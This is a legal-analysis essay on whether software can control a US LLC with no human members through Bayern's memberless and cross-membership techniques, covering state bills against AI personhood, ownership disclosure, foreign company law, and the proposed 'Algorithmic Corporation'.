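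Compared with cross-membership, this arrangement avoids doubt about whether the company has real members, but those members can go to court. Many statutes let a member ask a judge to dissolve a deadlocked LLC. Courts seldom do so, and a New York appellate court has held that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company cannot operate under its agreement to achieve its purpose. A storage company whose software kept serving customers would have a strong argument against dissolution. But any of the 1,000 members could bring the case, and a promise never to ask for dissolution might not be enforceable, since RULLCA does not let members eliminate a court's power to dissolve the company.

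Bayern distinguishes this from the fragile arrangement in which one cooperative founder stays on as the only member. In a shorter article the same year, he put less weight on the difference, suggesting that one person's formal authority to change the agreement hardly affects whether the company is viable. That may be true of the company's legal standing, but the software is less independent under a single founder, who could take back control just by changing his mind. Bayern's 1,000 members would have to find one another, organize a vote and persuade at least ten people to break a promise they took money to make.

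## What courts, legislatures and foreign law could do about it

Scherer's objections about the wording of the statutes reflect a broader one, that judges would reject a company with no humans in control as absurd even if the text seems to allow it. Courts do sometimes refuse to read a statute literally when no legislature could have wanted the result. In a post for the Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Bayern called this objection a typical response from lawyers who hear his argument. He says he would happily avoid a literal reading that led to bad results. But he thinks a court would need a substantive reason to stop his technique, and that such a reason is hard to find once the question comes up in a real dispute.

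### The robot's house

Bayern imagines a robot that controls an LLC and has it buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company that owns it. They, or perhaps the person who sold the house, ask a court to hold that the founder could not validly leave the company and that the company has dissolved.

Bayern first argues that if the court agreed, it could hardly return the house to the seller and also let the seller keep the $350,000. If the company were a cloud-storage service, it might have completed millions of transactions before anyone sued.

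This is a good argument against reversing the company's past dealings, but a court could dissolve the company without reversing any of them. As Bayern argues against Scherer, dissolution only begins the winding up. Someone could sell the house for $390,000 and pay the company's debts. A founder who had kept his right to distributions could claim the money left over, but if nobody held such a right, the court would have to decide who received it. In a cross-membership pair, the money would ordinarily go to the other company, which the same software might control, so dissolving only one company would achieve little.

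Bayern also asks who would have standing, meaning the right to bring such a claim. The seller received the full price. The neighbours may dislike living beside a robot's house, but he sees no provision of the LLC statutes that they could invoke. Standing protects the company less than this example suggests, because it restricts only people who want to sue. If the seller changed his mind before handing over the house and the LLC sued him to enforce the contract, he could argue in his defence that nobody had authority to sign for the LLC. A bank that doubted the company's authority could refuse to lend to it. Bayern also accepts that the state can seek to dissolve the company without waiting for a private party to sue.

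Bayern responds to the absurdity objection by pointing out that lawyers already form companies without members and that software already accepts orders and raises salaries. The combination troubles Scherer, but Bayern complains that he gives little reason for this beyond its novelty and a dictionary's description of law as something that orders human activities. Bayern gives the example of an organization that uses software to award grants to people who produce a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, because its organizers don't want any discretion over the money. The beneficiaries are all human, although none is a member, and a court would struggle to call the purpose absurd.

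Bayern is less persuasive when he argues that an idea can't be absurd if scholars have debated it for decades. He cites the European Parliament's suggestion that sophisticated robots might one day have the status of "electronic persons." But the Parliament was proposing a new legal status, which is little evidence that existing company law already provides one. In a 2017 paper, Bayern and colleagues asked whether so large a change should rest on rules meant for temporary situations, such as the gap between one owner and the next. A judge might well ask the same about a memberless LLC. This concern applies less to cross-membership, which doesn't rely on those rules.

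Bayern also notes that once the founder leaves, no member can overrule the software, but customers can still sue the company and regulators can still prohibit what it does. If such companies cause harm, he thinks the law should address the harm and leave their internal structure alone. He sets aside the question of whether fraud would become too hard to police because it requires human intent.

No known court ruling addresses either of Bayern's routes, and no founder is documented as having completed one. The closest thing to a test is LoPucki's Delaware charter, which no court has reviewed. Bayern wrote in 2019 that he expected no answers about who could sue, or for what, until such companies existed.

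### State laws on AI personhood

Bayern concedes that a legislature could repeal the provisions he relies on. State lawmakers have instead mostly tried to keep AI systems from becoming legal persons themselves. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article published by the California Law Review, discusses laws against AI personhood in Idaho and Utah. Fox News describes Idaho's measure, House Bill 720 of 2022, as reserving legal rights and personhood for human beings.

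A law that only denies personhood to AI doesn't cover Bayern's technique, because the legal person is the LLC, not the software. A court also could not apply Idaho's measure as described, because a rule that only humans can be legal persons would abolish every company in the state.

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thad Claggett introduced in the 2025–2026 session, goes further. Besides declaring AI systems nonsentient and denying them personhood, it would bar them from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity and void any such appointment. Software in Bayern's LLC holds no office, and in a cross-membership pair each company's formal manager is the other company. A court could still decide that software with the final say on everything has a role similar to a manager's. It might then strike the part of the operating agreement that puts the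 software in charge, leaving nobody able to run the company.

The bill's property rules are harder to apply. An AI system could not own or hold title to anything, which makes no difference when the LLC holds the title. But the bill would also attribute assets that an AI system manages to "the person responsible for" developing, deploying or operating it. Since a company counts as a person under the bill, the responsible person could be the LLC, in which case nothing would change. The responsible person could also be the founder, who would then get back the property he had given away. The bill doesn't explain how to choose between a developer and an operator when they are different persons.

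The bill's liability rules have a similar gap. The owner of an AI system would have to supervise it, but an owner can be a company, and an LLC with no humans in it has only the software to do the supervising. The founder might still be liable, because the bill would let an injured person seek damages from a "key stakeholder" behind a company on proof that someone used the corporate structure to deflect liability for harm done by AI. It is debatable whether a founder who has left would still be a stakeholder.

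The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on November 13, 2025. Missouri lawmakers took up similar proposals for the 2026 session. House Bill 1769 would bar AI systems from managing companies or owning property, and House Bill 1746 uses almost the same words, according to summaries from the Missouri House of Representatives. Like Ohio's bill, the Missouri bills would apply to Bayern's LLC only if a court treated obeying software as a form of appointing it.

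The Institute for Family Studies (2026), which opposes AI personhood, warned in a policy brief that existing law on the rights of business corporations might serve as a basis for it. Legislatures could require every LLC to have a human member or manager. Requiring a human member would rule out both of Bayern's routes. Requiring a human manager would at least give somebody the authority to overrule the software, provided the operating agreement could not remove that authority. Making the 90-day limit on memberless companies mandatory would not alone prevent cross-membership.

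Other states have moved in the opposite direction. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) observed that several had changed their business law to accommodate companies that operate entirely through computer code. A Vermont statute that Bayern cites lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology." Such laws don't by themselves permit a company without human members, but they make it harder to argue that control by software has no place in company law.

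LoPucki doubts that any state could solve the problem alone, because states compete to sell company charters. These sales supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. He imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 percent chance of banning algorithmic entities. An entity with a copy in all ten could expect one copy to survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction would not ban them would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

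### Disclosing who owns a company

A ban would also be hard to enforce if the state didn't know who controlled the companies it had chartered. LoPucki points out that most states never ask, so they have nothing to give the police. Shell companies made about three-quarters of the purchases of homes above $5 million in Los Angeles over a three-year period, according to press reports he cites. The neighbours in Bayern's example might therefore see only an LLC's name on the deed, as they would for many human owners.

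When LoPucki wrote in 2018, a bill requiring companies to identify the humans who control them had been before Congress for nine years and had little chance of passing. Congress later passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, but the US Treasury has since exempted companies formed in the United States, so only certain foreign companies still have to report. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that the exemption was in force in January 2026 and that Delaware requires a new LLC to disclose little more than its registered office and agent. New York passed its own disclosure law for LLCs in 2023, but that law uses the federal definition of a reporting company, so the federal exemption made it doubtful that the law covers American LLCs.

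LoPucki's complaint therefore still largely holds for the companies Bayern has in mind. A working disclosure rule would at least raise the problem when the companies were asked to name their owners, because a cross-membership pair has no human owner. But the rule would depend on honest answers, and the bill LoPucki described did not require the government to check them. Operating agreements are also private, so an outsider might never learn that an agreement puts software in control.

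### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

Bayern and colleagues found that no form of company in these three countries is as flexible as the American LLC. The usual obstacle is a requirement that humans direct the company, whoever owns it.

A *GmbH*, the German equivalent of an LLC, can lose its only member, for instance by inheriting that member's shares. German scholars have argued since 1915 about what happens next. Most now think that the company can exist without members only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of their main reasons is that a company without members has no body capable of making decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that software could make the decisions, but they acknowledge that German law allows only natural persons (human beings) to be directors. LoPucki quotes another provision, which makes shareholders liable for damage if they intentionally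 or through gross negligence let someone who may not be a director manage the company.

Bayern and colleagues also state, apparently mistakenly, that a *GmbH*'s sole member must be a natural person. The clause they quote refers only to "one person or several persons," and German companies commonly own *GmbH* subsidiaries outright. The membership rule therefore does not prevent cross-membership in Germany, but the requirement of a human director is a more serious barrier.

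Swiss law blocks more of the technique. A stock corporation may not own all its own shares, either directly or through a subsidiary, and both stock corporations and the Swiss version of the LLC need a human in charge. That person could let software run the business, but a court might then hold the person liable for the software's decisions as if he or she had made them.

A Swiss foundation looks more promising because it never has members. It consists of property that someone has dedicated to a purpose, such as maintaining a public garden. A foundation could probably run an automated service for the public's benefit, though perhaps not software that benefits nobody. But even after the founder leaves, it needs a board of trustees, which the Swiss government expects to have at least three human members, and a public authority supervises it permanently.

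In the United Kingdom, every company must have at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership has no such requirement. It needs two members, both of which may be companies, and they can agree to treat software's decisions as the partnership's own. The partnership would then have no human members, but any British company that served as a member would still need a human director.

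Bayern and colleagues also consider having both members of an LLP withdraw at the same moment. No rule automatically liquidates the partnership, and the statute that makes a lone remaining member liable after six months would apply to nobody. They don't expect the arrangement to last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind the partnership up, and a partnership with no members to authenticate its accounts could eventually be removed from the register.

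A founder might instead form an American LLC and have it do business in Europe. Bayern and colleagues are unsure how far other countries would tolerate this, because recognizing foreign companies presupposes some familiarity with what those companies are for. In Germany, a litigant might argue that letting a machine hold rights offends human dignity, but Bayern and colleagues doubt that constitutional judges would impose a complete ban in advance.

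### Whether removing the humans makes matters worse

Bayern sees few general dangers in allowing such companies and favours experimentation. He argues that any software can already get much the same powers from one willing human who owns a company and does whatever the software recommends, so removing that human adds little.

LoPucki argues that replacing a human controller with software makes a great difference. Even unscrupulous people usually have limits on the harm they will do, while software may operate without regard for the people it harms. The state can imprison human controllers, and their friends and relatives can shame them. Software is also easier to copy than a human controller is to replace. A court may have grounds to treat several copies of a company as one if the same person controls them, but copies without a human controller lack that link.

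His point about deterrence is the most persuasive. A human who approves everything the software proposes may restrain it no more than an empty company would, but he can still step in, and the threat of prison gives him a reason to. How ruthless a company is depends more on its software. An automated storage service, for example, has no sympathy for its customers but has few ways to hurt them.

Bayern and colleagues suggest that software that has to adapt to new circumstances may need to hire programmers, who could end up as the only people with real influence over it. Company law gives these programmers no formal role, so they might influence the company without owing the duties that directors and managers owe.

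Arbel and colleagues propose letting AI systems run a business that humans own. Their "Algorithmic Corporation," or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and be sued, much like Bayern's LLC. But identifiable humans would have to own it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. Each official act would carry a digital certificate that a bank or customer could check against a national registry. The company could not escape responsibility by claiming that an AI system had exceeded its authority.

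The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, although courts could hold them personally liable in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding. Arbel and colleagues therefore don't rely on the owners alone to prevent harm. They argue that an AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so a court can influence its behaviour by taking the company's assets. This partly answers LoPucki's claim that such entities cannot be deterred. Taking assets works best against capable systems with long-term plans. It would not change how a simple billing program behaves, and it might not deter a system that needed the assets for only one harmful act.

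Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt the A-corp voluntarily. They propose eventually requiring AI systems to use one for significant dealings with the public, and requiring businesses to check the systems' credentials. This requirement would affect Bayern's technique more than a ban on AI managers would. A state could enforce it against companies doing business there, wherever they were formed, without deciding who their members were. Bayern's pair of LLCs might still exist under the law of the state that chartered them, but their software could not lawfully have significant dealings with the public through them until a human agreed to own an A-corp.
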